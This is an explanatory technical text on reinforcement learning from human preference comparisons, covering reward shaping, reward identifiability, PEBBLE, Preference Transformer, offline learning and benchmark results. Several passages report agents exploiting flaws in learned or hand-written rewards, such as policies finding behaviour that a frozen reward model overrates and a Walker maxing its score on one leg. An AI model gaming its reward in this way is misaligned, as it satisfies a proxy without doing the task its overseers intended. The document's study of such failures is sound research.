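Some changes to a reward function alter the predicted labels but leave the best policy alone. The standard example is potential-based shaping. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it leaves:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

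With no discounting (γ = 1), the potential of each state inside a clip is added once and subtracted once. Over a clip that runs from s₀ to sₙ, only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R'(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the clip's score discounts later steps, the added amount is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Over a complete run it is −Φ(s₀), because terminal states must have a potential of zero and, in an endless run, γⁿ approaches zero. The agent can't change its starting state, so every policy's score changes by the same amount and the best policy remains the same.

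Suppose an agent moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 10, and the only true reward is 1 for arriving at position 10. Shaping adds the change in a potential equal to the position minus 10, with no discounting. One clip shows the agent moving from position 2 to position 5, and another shows it going from position 7 to position 6 in three steps. Both clips earn a true reward of zero, so under the true reward the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 50% chance that a rater chooses either one. With shaping, the clips score +3 and −1, and the predicted chance of choosing the first rises to 98%. A rater who prefers visible progress will produce labels that fit the shaped reward much better than the true one. A policy that maximises the shaped reward will still solve the task, and the agent will probably learn it faster because it receives some reward before it arrives.

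Shaping also explains why adding a constant c to every reward is harmless in an endless task. If every state has the same potential, −c/(1 − γ), shaping adds exactly c to each step's reward. When an episode can end, the terminal state's potential has to be zero, so shaping adds c/(1 − γ) to the last step's reward. With c = 1.5 and γ = 0.995, that is 300. Adding c to every step without this final adjustment is not shaping, and it can change the best policy.

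### What unlimited comparisons would determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible after an unlimited number of comparisons. They considered environments with finitely many states and actions, and raters who choose according to discounted returns. They assumed that noisy raters make mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, at a known rate.

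| What the rater compares | Mistakes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of every length | Bradley-Terry | Only rewards for transitions that can't happen |
| Complete runs | Bradley-Terry | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and rewards for transitions the agent can't reach |
| Clips of every length | None | At least the scale, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
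| Complete runs | None | At least the scale and everything open for complete runs with mistakes |

The result in the top row is weaker in practice than it sounds, because it requires comparisons between clips of different lengths, including a single step against an empty clip. An empty clip scores zero, so the odds of choosing the step over it determine the step's reward, including any constant. But no one can watch an empty clip, and most methods use pairs of equal length, so in practice the constant remains undetermined. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on clip length to future work. They also warn that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the rater's mistakes, because the odds measure how much better one clip is only if mistakes become rarer at the assumed rate as the difference in reward grows.

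Both rows with Bradley-Terry mistakes are good enough for someone who only wants the best policy in the same environment, but error-free comparisons of clips are not, as the gamble shows. Demonstrations by an optimal expert leave the reward more ambiguous than almost any other source that Skalse and colleagues studied, since any reward function that makes the same actions optimal fits them. This partly supports the complaint that demonstrations don't determine the reward, at least compared with an idealised set of noisy preferences.

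### Reward models that use the whole clip

The reward function described so far depends only on the current state and action, and every step counts equally. But a person might judge a step by what came before it, or judge a whole segment by one striking moment. In that case, there may be no reward function of this kind that fits the labels. Christiano and colleagues mentioned that a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, could make the reward depend on the whole sequence of observations.

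Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, relaxed both assumptions. Their model is a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and it scores a clip as

$$S(A) = \sum_{t} w_t\,\hat{r}_t$$

The reward r̂ₜ depends on everything in the clip up to step t. The importance weight wₜ depends on the whole clip, and the weights add up to 1. The model learns both from the usual cross-entropy loss. In two example clips of a four-legged robot in a maze, the weight rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over.

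Kim and colleagues tested the model on recorded behaviour, with no new interaction during training. They labelled three-second clips themselves, answering between 100 and 1,000 queries for each of twelve data sets. They also had a program label clips by their true total reward. The table gives average scores over eight runs per data set. Scores for the robot arm are success rates in per cent, and for the other tasks 100 is expert level.

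| Task | True reward | Ordinary network, human labels | Recurrent network, human labels | Preference Transformer, human labels | Ordinary network, program's labels | Preference Transformer, program's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 26.3 | 50.0 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 77.6 |

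Most of the transformer's lead over the ordinary network in the maze probably has little to do with how people judge clips. It led by 29 points with human labels and still by 24 points with the program's labels, which follow the standard assumptions exactly. Kim and colleagues suggest that using history gives the agent a better-shaped reward. In locomotion, about 18 of the 21 points gained with human labels come from a single Hopper data set on which the ordinary network almost always failed. The two models were about equal on the two Walker data sets.

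The labels train the weighted sum, but the agent receives the rewards r̂ₜ without their weights. A step with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the loss, so the labels hardly constrain its reward, yet that reward counts in full when the agent learns. Hejna and Sadigh also call it theoretically inconsistent to combine a history-dependent reward with a learning algorithm that assumes the reward depends only on the current state and action. When Kim and colleagues gave the policy some history too, by including the previous predicted reward, the scores fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in the maze and from 83.7 to 76.9 in locomotion. They think this happened because they had kept algorithm settings chosen for the standard case.

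Later results are mixed. Hejna and Sadigh report that a method with no separate reward network and far fewer parameters performs competitively with transformer-based rewards. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested Preference Transformer on a new collection of robot-arm data, where an ordinary reward network did poorly on many tasks even with 1,000 labels. The transformer didn't solve the problem, and existing methods in general rarely did better than the ordinary network. Tu and colleagues also got worse results with the transformer's rewards than with an ordinary network's. On Hopper, the transformer's rewards rose and fell with a period of 200 steps, possibly because the model was scoring sequences longer than the clips it had learned from. However, in the 2026 experiments by Yuan and colleagues on crowd workers' labels, most of the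 improvement came from letting the reward depend on earlier steps.

History is clearly useful when the task requires it. Kim and colleagues used 300 queries to teach the Hopper to do two backflips in one jump. The robot's current pose and speed don't show how many times it has already turned, so a reward based on them alone can't depend on the number of flips. The agent trained with an ordinary reward network failed to learn the double flip.

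## How is a policy trained on a reward that keeps changing?

As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume a fixed reward function, but here the reward model changes while the policy is learning from it. Such a reward is called non-stationary.

Refitting the reward model changes the predicted reward of old states as well as new ones, because all the predictions come from the same weights. Rescaling the reward changes it too. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on both comparisons and expert demonstrations in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, and renormalised the reward every 100,000 steps. After each rescaling, the same screen could earn a different reward even if the model still ranked every clip in the same order.

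Christiano and colleagues normally collected labels throughout training. Fitting the reward model once, on clips from the untrained policy, would keep the reward fixed, but those clips show little of what a trained policy will do. When they tried it, the policy behaved bizarrely, as a later section describes. Their normal labelling rate fell as training went on. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the labels were for clips from the untrained policy, and the rate then fell to half its initial value after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. For the Atari games, they also trained the reward model for 200 passes before the policy started learning, to make the policy less likely to learn lasting bad habits from an untrained reward model.

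An experiment by Ibarz and colleagues suggests that the changes themselves do little harm. For each of nine Atari games, they froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. If a changing reward were a serious handicap, the new agent should have done better than one trained while the reward model was still changing. It didn't do significantly better in any game. In three games it did much worse, because it found behaviour that the frozen model overrated. That failure may have hidden some benefit of a fixed reward in those three games, but it doesn't explain the lack of improvement in the other six.

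### On-policy and off-policy learning

How much a changing reward matters depends on how long the learning algorithm keeps old experience. An on-policy algorithm learns only from behaviour that the current policy has just produced. It uses each batch of steps for one update, or a few, and then throws the batch away. The reason lies in the basic policy-gradient update:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi_\phi}\left[\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a|s)\, A(s,a)\right]$$

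Here φ is the policy's weights, and A(s, a) is the advantage, which is how much better action a is than the policy's average action in state s. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The formula averages over steps taken by the current policy, so using steps from an older policy would give the wrong average.

An off-policy algorithm can also learn from the experience of older versions of the policy, which it keeps in a replay buffer. This is a large store of transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard buffer as drawing transitions uniformly at random, so old and new ones are equally likely to be drawn. Because each transition can contribute to many updates,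 off-policy algorithms usually need far less interaction with the environment than on-policy ones.

Christiano and colleagues wanted methods that cope well with a changing reward, so they chose on-policy algorithms. These train the policy on fresh behaviour scored by the newest reward model and discard old rewards along with the old data. For the Atari games, they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which ran 16 copies of the game in parallel and updated the policy every five steps. For the robots, they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can shift the policy's action probabilities.

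This choice reduces the problem but does not fully remove it. A2C adds up a few steps of predicted reward and relies on a learned value estimate for later rewards. When the reward model changes, the value estimate still reflects the old rewards until further training corrects it.

Christiano and colleagues kept settings that worked for ordinary rewards, except for TRPO's entropy bonus. Entropy measures how random the policy's actions are, and the bonus adds reward for keeping them random. TRPO normally relies on its small updates to keep the policy exploring. That may not be enough when the reward changes, because the policy can settle into one way of moving before labels arrive that favour another. They set the bonus to 0.01 for every robot except the Swimmer, which got 0.001. These bonuses are small. If the policy draws an action from a normal distribution, halving the spread lowers the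 entropy by 0.69, which at a setting of 0.01 reduces the bonus by about 0.007, while the rewards have a standard deviation of 1.

On-policy learning uses a lot of experience. The Atari runs, for example, lasted 50 million steps each. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) argue in *PEBBLE* that learning slowly from experience also makes the method less efficient in its use of human feedback.

Off-policy learning on a learned reward was already possible by then. Ibarz and colleagues used a version of deep Q-learning, an off-policy algorithm, and handled the changing reward by not storing rewards in the replay buffer. Whenever the algorithm drew a transition, the current reward model computed its reward. They judged this approach about as successful as the 2017 method.

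### How PEBBLE works

PEBBLE (unsupervised pre-training and preference-based learning via relabelling experience) combines an off-policy algorithm with a period of exploration before the first query. It was built for continuous control, where the agent sets quantities such as joint torques.

The agent first explores for 10,000 steps with no labels at all. An untrained policy acts at random, so its clips cover few states and show little coherent behaviour for a person to judge. Lee and colleagues therefore reward the agent for visiting a wide range of states, which means maximising the entropy of the states it visits:

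$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(s)\right]$$

Nobody knows the density p(s), but the distances between recorded states give an estimate. If a state's k-th nearest neighbour is far away, few recorded states lie around it and the density there is low. In q dimensions, the volume that contains the k neighbours grows with the q-th power of the distance to the farthest of them. The estimate of −log p(s) is therefore q times the logarithm of that distance, plus a constant. Dropping the constants leaves the exploration reward:

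$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest neighbour of s in the replay buffer. A state gets a reward of 0.69 if its k-th neighbour is at distance 2, and −2.30 if that neighbour is at distance 0.1. The program divides these rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. This reward also changes during training, because a posture stops being new once the agent has tried it several times.

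Labelling then takes place in sessions. Every so many steps, the program picks a batch of clip pairs and a person or simulated teacher compares them. (By default it picks pairs whose outcome the reward model finds hardest to predict. A later section compares ways of choosing queries.) The program then refits three reward networks with the usual cross-entropy loss and averages them. The schedule depended on the task:

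| Tasks | Steps per clip | Steps between sessions | Queries per session | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah | 50 | 20,000 | 140 | 1,400 |
| Quadruped | 50 | 20,000 | 70 | 1,400 |
| Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 10 | 2,400 | 64 | 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 |
| Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 10 | 4,800 | 128 | 25,000 or 50,000 |

For the first two rows, Lee and colleagues also tried budgets of 700 and 400 labels, with fewer labels per session. With a budget of 1,400, the labels for Walker ran out after ten sessions, or roughly 200,000 steps, so no new labels changed the reward after that.

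After each refit, the program recomputes the reward of every transition in the replay buffer, including those from the exploration period, which originally had a reward for novelty. A fall that earned a high reward for being unusual becomes an example of poor walking. The early exploration therefore supplies training data for the policy as well as clips for the teacher.

The review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names the computation needed for relabelling as the method's main limitation. For the locomotion tasks, this computation looks small. A buffer of 200,000 transitions is the size of about 195 of the policy learner's batches of 1,024. If the learner makes one update per step, as is common, it draws some 20 million transitions between two sessions. Relabelling the buffer once then takes much less computation than calculating the reward at every draw, which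 is what Ibarz and colleagues did. Relabelling is more of a concern when the reward model is refitted often or has to process images.

Between sessions, PEBBLE trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. SAC learns a Q-function, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For each transition drawn from the buffer, it reduces the squared difference between the Q-function's estimate and a target:

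$$\left(Q(s,a) - \hat{r}(s,a) - \gamma \bar{V}(s')\right)^2, \qquad \bar{V}(s') = \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\left[\bar{Q}(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'|s')\right]$$

The target is the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′. The bars mark a slowly updated copy of the Q-function, which keeps the target from changing too quickly. The α term rewards randomness, much like TRPO's entropy bonus. SAC then adjusts the policy to favour actions with high Q-values, again with a bonus for randomness, and the cycle repeats.

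### What goes wrong without relabelling

If the program left old rewards in the buffer, the Q-function would learn from several reward functions at once. Suppose an early reward model gives a walker 1 per step for lying on its back and kicking. After the next session, the reward model gives 0 for kicking and 0.5 for walking. If three-quarters of the stored kicking transitions still carry the old reward, the squared error is smallest when the Q-function values kicking at 0.75 per step. With PEBBLE's discount factor of 0.99, and ignoring the bonus for randomness, the Q-function then values kicking forever at 75 and walking forever at 50. SAC will train the policy to kick, although the current reward model gives walking the higher reward.

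New transitions gradually dilute the old ones, so the error would shrink if the reward then stayed fixed, but the next session changes the reward again. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2022) gives the same explanation for robots that learn to move among people, which is that off-policy learning keeps reusing inaccurate rewards from reward models that are still being trained. The method in that paper also relabels all its stored experience after each refit.

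Relabelling corrects the data immediately, but the Q-function's weights still reflect the old rewards until further updates correct them. A2C's value estimate also needs further updates to correct it.

### PEBBLE's results

Lee and colleagues ran each benchmark experiment ten times with a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On three locomotion tasks (Cheetah running, Walker walking and Quadruped walking), PEBBLE with 1,400 labels performed as well as SAC trained directly on the true reward.

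For comparison, Lee and colleagues reimplemented the 2017 method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer on-policy algorithm. This version, Preference PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. It makes sense to compare each method with the same algorithm trained on the true reward, because SAC usually needs less experience than PPO whatever the reward. But the two methods also differ in pre-training and in how they choose queries. Preference PPO performed better on the Walker and Quadruped tasks when pre-training was added, so off-policy learning doesn't account for the whole gap.

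The PEBBLE paper also reports tests on six robot-arm tasks from the Meta-world benchmark, with random starting and goal positions. On all six, PEBBLE matched the success rate of SAC trained on the true reward and beat Preference PPO. The harder tasks took a great many labels, though. At three to five seconds per answer, the raters' pace in the 2017 experiments, 50,000 labels would take a person between 42 and 69 hours. PEBBLE's clips for these tasks were shorter, but the labeling would still be far from a practical amount of human work.

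Lee and colleagues tested what each part of PEBBLE contributed by comparing versions of it on Quadruped walking, with 1,400 labels and ten runs per version. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding pre-training made learning faster and raised the final performance further. In a separate test on the same task, longer clips worked better than single steps, as Christiano and colleagues had also found. These results all come from one of the harder tasks, so the size of the gains may not carry over to easier ones.

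Assuming a perfect teacher is a more important limitation, because *B-Pref* found that PEBBLE and Preference PPO were both very sensitive to wrong labels.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel also labelled one-second clips themselves to teach behaviours for which the benchmark has no reward. No behaviour took more than an hour of human time. The Hopper learned a backflip from 50 queries, a cart learned to swing a pole around from 50, and the Quadruped learned to wave whichever front leg they chose from 200. The 2017 backflip took 900 queries, but it used a different simulation and the task was to keep flipping and land upright each time, so the drop from 900 to 50 overstates the improvement.

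In another test, they taught the Walker to walk on two legs with 200 queries. An agent trained on the benchmark's own reward had reached the maximum score using only one leg. The human labels could therefore correct a flaw in the hand-written reward that no simulated teacher using that reward could. These experiments have no numerical score, and the people giving the labels knew exactly how the method worked. The experiments show that a few dozen well-informed answers can be enough to teach a simple behaviour, but they provide little evidence of how many an ordinary user would need.

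### Learning from a fixed data set

In the offline variant, the agent never acts during training and learns only from behaviour that has already been recorded, perhaps from earlier robot runs. Shin (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, proposed a version that needs neither new runs on a physical system nor an accurate simulator.

In offline reinforcement learning, the program starts with a data set of transitions without rewards. It cuts pairs of clips from the data set, and a person or simulated teacher compares them, as in the experiments of Kim and colleagues. The program fits the reward model to these labels, writes a predicted reward into every transition, and trains a policy on the data set with an offline algorithm. In the simplest case it does this once, so the reward stays fixed and the data set never needs relabelling. Shin's version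 learns a distribution over possible reward functions and uses it to choose informative queries from the data set.

Offline training has a different problem in place of the changing reward. SAC's target depends on the value of the actions that the policy would take in the next state. If the dataset doesn't include such an action in that state, its Q-value is a guess, and a policy trained to maximize Q-values will tend to favor actions whose values are overestimated. An online agent would correct the error by trying the action, but an offline agent can't, so the error persists and spreads to earlier states through the targets.

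Offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Some lower the Q-values of actions missing from the data. Implicit Q-learning, a popular alternative, never evaluates missing actions during training. It estimates a state's value from the Q-values of recorded actions, using a squared error that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions, with Q-values of 0 and 10. An ordinary squared error gives the state a value of 5. With a weight of 0.7 on underestimates and 0.3 on overestimates, the value is 7, closer to the better action's Q-value. The policy then learns to imitate recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q-value exceeds the state's value.

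Staying close to the data also helps because the reward model is most reliable on behaviour like that in the labelled clips. The drawback is that nobody compares clips of the new policy, so if it finds behaviour that the reward model overrates, no later label will correct the mistake. The restriction can also shape the policy so strongly that the reward hardly matters. Shin found that even a trivial reward function often produced a good policy on common offline benchmarks. The implications for reported results are discussed in a later section.

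### What methods of 2025 and 2026 keep

Methods that still interact with the environment usually build on PEBBLE. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls it a state-of-the-art algorithm, but criticises its assumption of a perfect teacher. *PRIMT* (2025) uses PEBBLE's exploration period, SAC and relabelling in every method it compares. *PB²* (2025) trains a population of policies, each with its own exploration period and replay buffer, and relabels all the buffers with one shared reward model. *SENIOR* (2025) also relabels its buffer, but adds a bonus that directs exploration towards states people seem to prefer. Most of the other successors listed in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) change which queries the program asks, how the agent explores, or how the reward model handles wrong labels and ties.

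*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, from August 2026, replaces the human with a vision-language model that ranks images of a robot arm, but trains the policy in much the same way. The agent explores for the first 9,000 of 100,000 steps. After that, the program refits the reward model and relabels the buffer every 500 steps, while SAC trains the policy. The paper adds a reset of the Q-functions after the exploration period, so they don't start out with values learned from the novelty reward.

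The paper also acknowledges that an agent that seeks out unusual states without any feedback during the exploration period may do something undesirable or dangerous, which matters because the eventual aim is to train physical robots. The experiments still include exploration because they take place in simulation, and because without it the first queries would all come from about one run.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exploration period with planning. The agent learns to predict how the environment responds to its actions, and it simulates many possible action sequences before it moves. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward and long-term value, with a bonus where its models of the reward, the environment or the value are uncertain. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Once the labels run out, a learned policy chooses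 the actions instead. *UBP2* handles the changing reward as Ibarz and colleagues did in 2018, by storing no rewards in the replay buffer and using the current reward model for each value update.

On ten Meta-world tasks with simulated labels, UBP2 had an average success rate of 76.1%, measured throughout training so that faster learning raises the score. Two methods without planning scored 60.8% and 61.6%. A version of UBP2 that planned without the uncertainty bonuses and used a more ordinary method of choosing queries scored 62.6%, so planning alone added very little. With the bonuses restored but the ordinary query method kept, the score was 69.3%.

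## How close does it come to training on the true reward in simulation?

Simulated benchmarks come with a reward function, which researchers can hide from the agent while it trains on comparisons and then use to score the finished policy. They usually measure this policy against a second agent, trained with the same learning algorithm directly on the true reward. By 2017, agents trained on comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward in simulated robot tasks. Atari games and robot-arm tasks have proved harder. This measure is unreliable on some popular datasets of recorded behaviour, because an agent can do well on them without any useful reward.

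### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Two tasks were to keep a single or double pendulum upright, one was to reach for a target with an arm, and five were to move a body to the right (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant). For each task they ran the method once with 700 human labels, and five times each with 350, 700 and 1,400 labels from an error-free simulated teacher. They also trained five agents on the true reward. They had modified this reward by removing the torque penalty and using a penalty instead of ending episodes early, so the scores aren't comparable with those on the standard tasks.

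With 700 labels, the method's average performance nearly matched that of training on the true reward on all eight tasks, but training was less stable and results varied more from run to run. With 1,400 simulated labels, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. The paper's tentative explanation is that the reward model gives credit to whatever usually comes before a reward, so the agent gets useful feedback sooner, much as it does with shaping in the corridor example.

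Human labels were usually a little less effective than simulated ones. In the worst case they were half as efficient, so 700 human labels worked about as well as 350 simulated ones. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels did significantly better than simulated ones. Raters were told to put standing upright first and to use speed only as a tiebreaker. The benchmark's reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Since the raters and the simulated teacher applied different standards, the better result may have come from the instruction as much as from human judgement.

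Each human curve comes from a single run. One of the researchers answered the queries for Cheetah and Reacher because time was short, and the Hopper's progress was irregular because a contractor didn't follow the usual labelling schedule. One run is not enough to show whether human labels are slightly better or slightly worse than simulated ones, especially since learned rewards make results vary more. Still, the method learned eight tasks from human answers, which is good evidence that it works with people.

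For the seven Atari games, they collected 5,500 human labels per game, again for a single run, and averaged the other curves over three runs. They blacked out the score on the screen so that the reward model couldn't use it, and asked raters to play each game for five minutes before labeling. They list budgets of 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated labels, the same as for the robots, but this is probably a mistake, since they later describe results with 3,300.

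On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated labels were enough for agents to match or nearly match those trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on simulated labels eventually came close but learned more slowly. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they never caught up, though they often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

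On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the gap: labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, and bursts of labelling that concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations.

Enduro, a driving game, was the exception. The agent scores by overtaking, which it rarely does while acting at random, so it can learn little from the true reward at first. A simulated teacher that uses the same reward has the same problem. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the resulting agent outscored the one trained on the true reward. Its results were only comparable to those of DQN, another reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from the game's score.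 The human labels therefore made up for one algorithm's poor exploration, but did not take the agent beyond what can be learned from the score.

On Qbert, however, the agent never learned to beat the first level with human labels, although with simulated labels it eventually performed nearly as well as with the true reward. This was probably because the clips lasted only 1.7 seconds, and short clips of Qbert can be confusing and hard to judge.

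The human experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours per task. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours of labelling, or about 5,000 answers, would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They put the cost of the day of computing needed for an Atari run at about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

They also taught three behaviours for which no reward existed, answering the queries themselves. The Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries. The Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries, in under an hour. In Enduro, the agent learned from about 1,300 queries to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. It did so for a substantial part of each episode, though changes in the background disrupted this. The results are presented as videos because there was no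 true reward to score them with.

### Robot control in 2026

Four years later, PEBBLE used 1,400 error-free labels to match SAC trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks. Simple locomotion with error-free labels is close to solved, and newer papers use such tasks to test harder conditions. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) builds on PEBBLE and includes the Walker from the DeepMind Control benchmark, with budgets of 500 to 5,000 comparisons. Its baseline is still SAC trained on the true reward, but its labels come from four simulated experts, who may answer at random or systematically choose the worse clip.

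Progress is uneven across the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, as the per-task results of Nabail and colleagues show. The table compares their planning method, UBP2, with two methods from 2022 that do not plan. RUNE gives the agent a bonus for exploring where its reward models disagree, and MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the Q-function performs. All labels are error-free. The scores are success rates in per cent, averaged over a million training steps.

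| Task | UBP2 | RUNE | MRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 97.8 | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| Handle Press | 93.4 | 84.5 | 81.5 |
| Window Close | 93.1 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Faucet Open | 89.5 | 83.1 | 80.1 |
| Coffee Button | 86.2 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| Door Unlock | 85.8 | 56.1 | 65.6 |
| Drawer Open | 77.7 | 35.9 | 38.1 |
| Door Open | 70.7 | 41.7 | 48.2 |
| Sweep Into | 36.4 | 35.5 | 28.3 |
| Hammer | 29.9 | 4.6 | 7.5 |

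All three methods learn the first five tasks quickly. UBP2 outperforms the other two on the next three, although some of its lead may come from tuning the planning horizon for each task. Sweep Into and Hammer remain difficult for every method. On Sweep Into, the gap between UBP2 and RUNE is far smaller than UBP2's standard error of about 12 points.

The comparison includes no agent trained on the true reward, so it ranks the methods but doesn't measure how far they fall short of such an agent. On Sweep Into, PEBBLE matched the performance of an agent trained on the true reward, but it used tens of thousands of labels.

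### Offline results with crowd workers' labels

Most of the large tests with human labels use recorded behaviour, because people can label a fixed data set once and other researchers can reuse the answers. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) recruited about 100 paid workers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. The workers saw a description of each task and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers mixed in queries they had answered themselves and discarded labels from workers who did badly on them. In a trial on a driving task, the examples and the filter together raised agreement with the researchers' answers to 98%.

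Much of the work used D4RL, a standard collection of data sets for offline learning. Its locomotion data come from policies of different quality. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, "replay" data from everything such a policy did while learning, and "medium-expert" data from both a half-trained policy and an expert. The table gives average scores over three runs, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. A standard reward network learned from either the crowd's labels or error-free labels produced by a program. Conservative Q-learning lowers the Q-values of actions missing from the data.

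| Tasks | Learning algorithm | True reward | Program's labels | Crowd's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | Implicit Q-learning | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Locomotion | Conservative Q-learning | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| Ant in a maze | Implicit Q-learning | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Ant in a maze | Conservative Q-learning | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 |
| Robot hand | Implicit Q-learning | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
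| Robot hand | Conservative Q-learning | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 |

The choice of algorithm affects performance more than who gave the labels. On locomotion tasks, replacing the true reward with one learned from crowdsourced labels lowers the score by 8 points with implicit Q-learning and by 28 with conservative Q-learning. Conservative Q-learning does far worse on some data sets, and its score on the Hopper replay data falls from 95.1 to 1.8.

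In the last row, the learned rewards score about 40 points higher than the true reward, but this isn't evidence that they are better rewards. Almost all of the difference comes from three data sets of expert behaviour on which conservative Q-learning failed completely with the true reward.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues also used 2,000 comparisons for each of five Atari games. They report that crowd labels consistently beat the program's labels and came close to the true reward, but on three of the games the difference between crowd and program is well within the variation between runs. The crowd's advantage is clearest on Breakout, where training on crowd labels gave an average score of 33.5, compared with 3.0 for the program's labels and 79.9 for the true reward. On Qbert, crowd labels did as well as the true reward (about 11,300 against 11,000), in contrast to the failure in 2017. The agent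 here learned from recordings of fairly competent play, so it didn't have to get past the first level by trial and error.

In three simulated driving scenarios, the average success rate was 71% with crowd labels, 63% with the program's labels and 70% with the hand-written reward. Yuan, Hao and colleagues had to design that reward themselves, combining eight factors. Matching it with crowd labels is useful because driving is closer than Hopper to the kind of task people would want comparisons for. But the success rates come from three runs, and the crowd labels had an advantage in only two of the scenarios.

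Scores from these labels are hard to compare across papers. Yuan, Wang and colleagues reused the crowd's labels to train a standard reward network, then trained a policy with implicit Q-learning, as *Uni-RLHF* had done. Their policy scored 27.5 on the Hopper's replay data, against 87.1 in *Uni-RLHF*, and 6.4 in one version of the large maze, against 49.9. The gains they report over the standard network may therefore partly reflect a weak baseline.

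The same caution applies to claims of beating the true reward. Yuan, Wang and colleagues report that their model did so on the Walker's medium-expert data, scoring 108.4. But in *Uni-RLHF*, implicit Q-learning with the true reward scored 111.7 on that data.

### Good scores without a useful reward

A policy trained on a learned reward can also score close to one trained on the true reward because the reward hardly affects the result. Shin tested this on D4RL by replacing every reward in a data set with zero or with the data set's average reward, so that the rewards carried no information about which actions were better. The table gives the resulting scores on some of the data sets, next to those of a random policy.

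| Data set | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, random behaviour | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

The learning algorithm, advantage-weighted regression, explains most of this. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with weights that grow exponentially with each action's advantage. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero, so all actions get the same weight and the policy copies the data. Copying is enough when the data show a competent Cheetah. In the maze data, the agent travels between randomly chosen points, so a policy that copies it rarely heads for the task's goal.

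The Hopper results also show the problem of the undetermined constant, because Hopper episodes normally end when the robot falls. This is probably why training on the average reward works better than training on a reward of zero with the Hopper's data. The difference is clearest on recordings of random behaviour, where the average reward does as well as the true reward. On the Cheetah, whose episodes don't end early, the average reward and zero reward give nearly equal results.

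On a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the true reward 100, the constant reward scores 97 on the Cheetah's medium data. Rewards that Shin learned from comparisons scored between 94 and 103 there, depending on how the program chose its queries, so none of these scores is evidence that the reward model learned anything about running.

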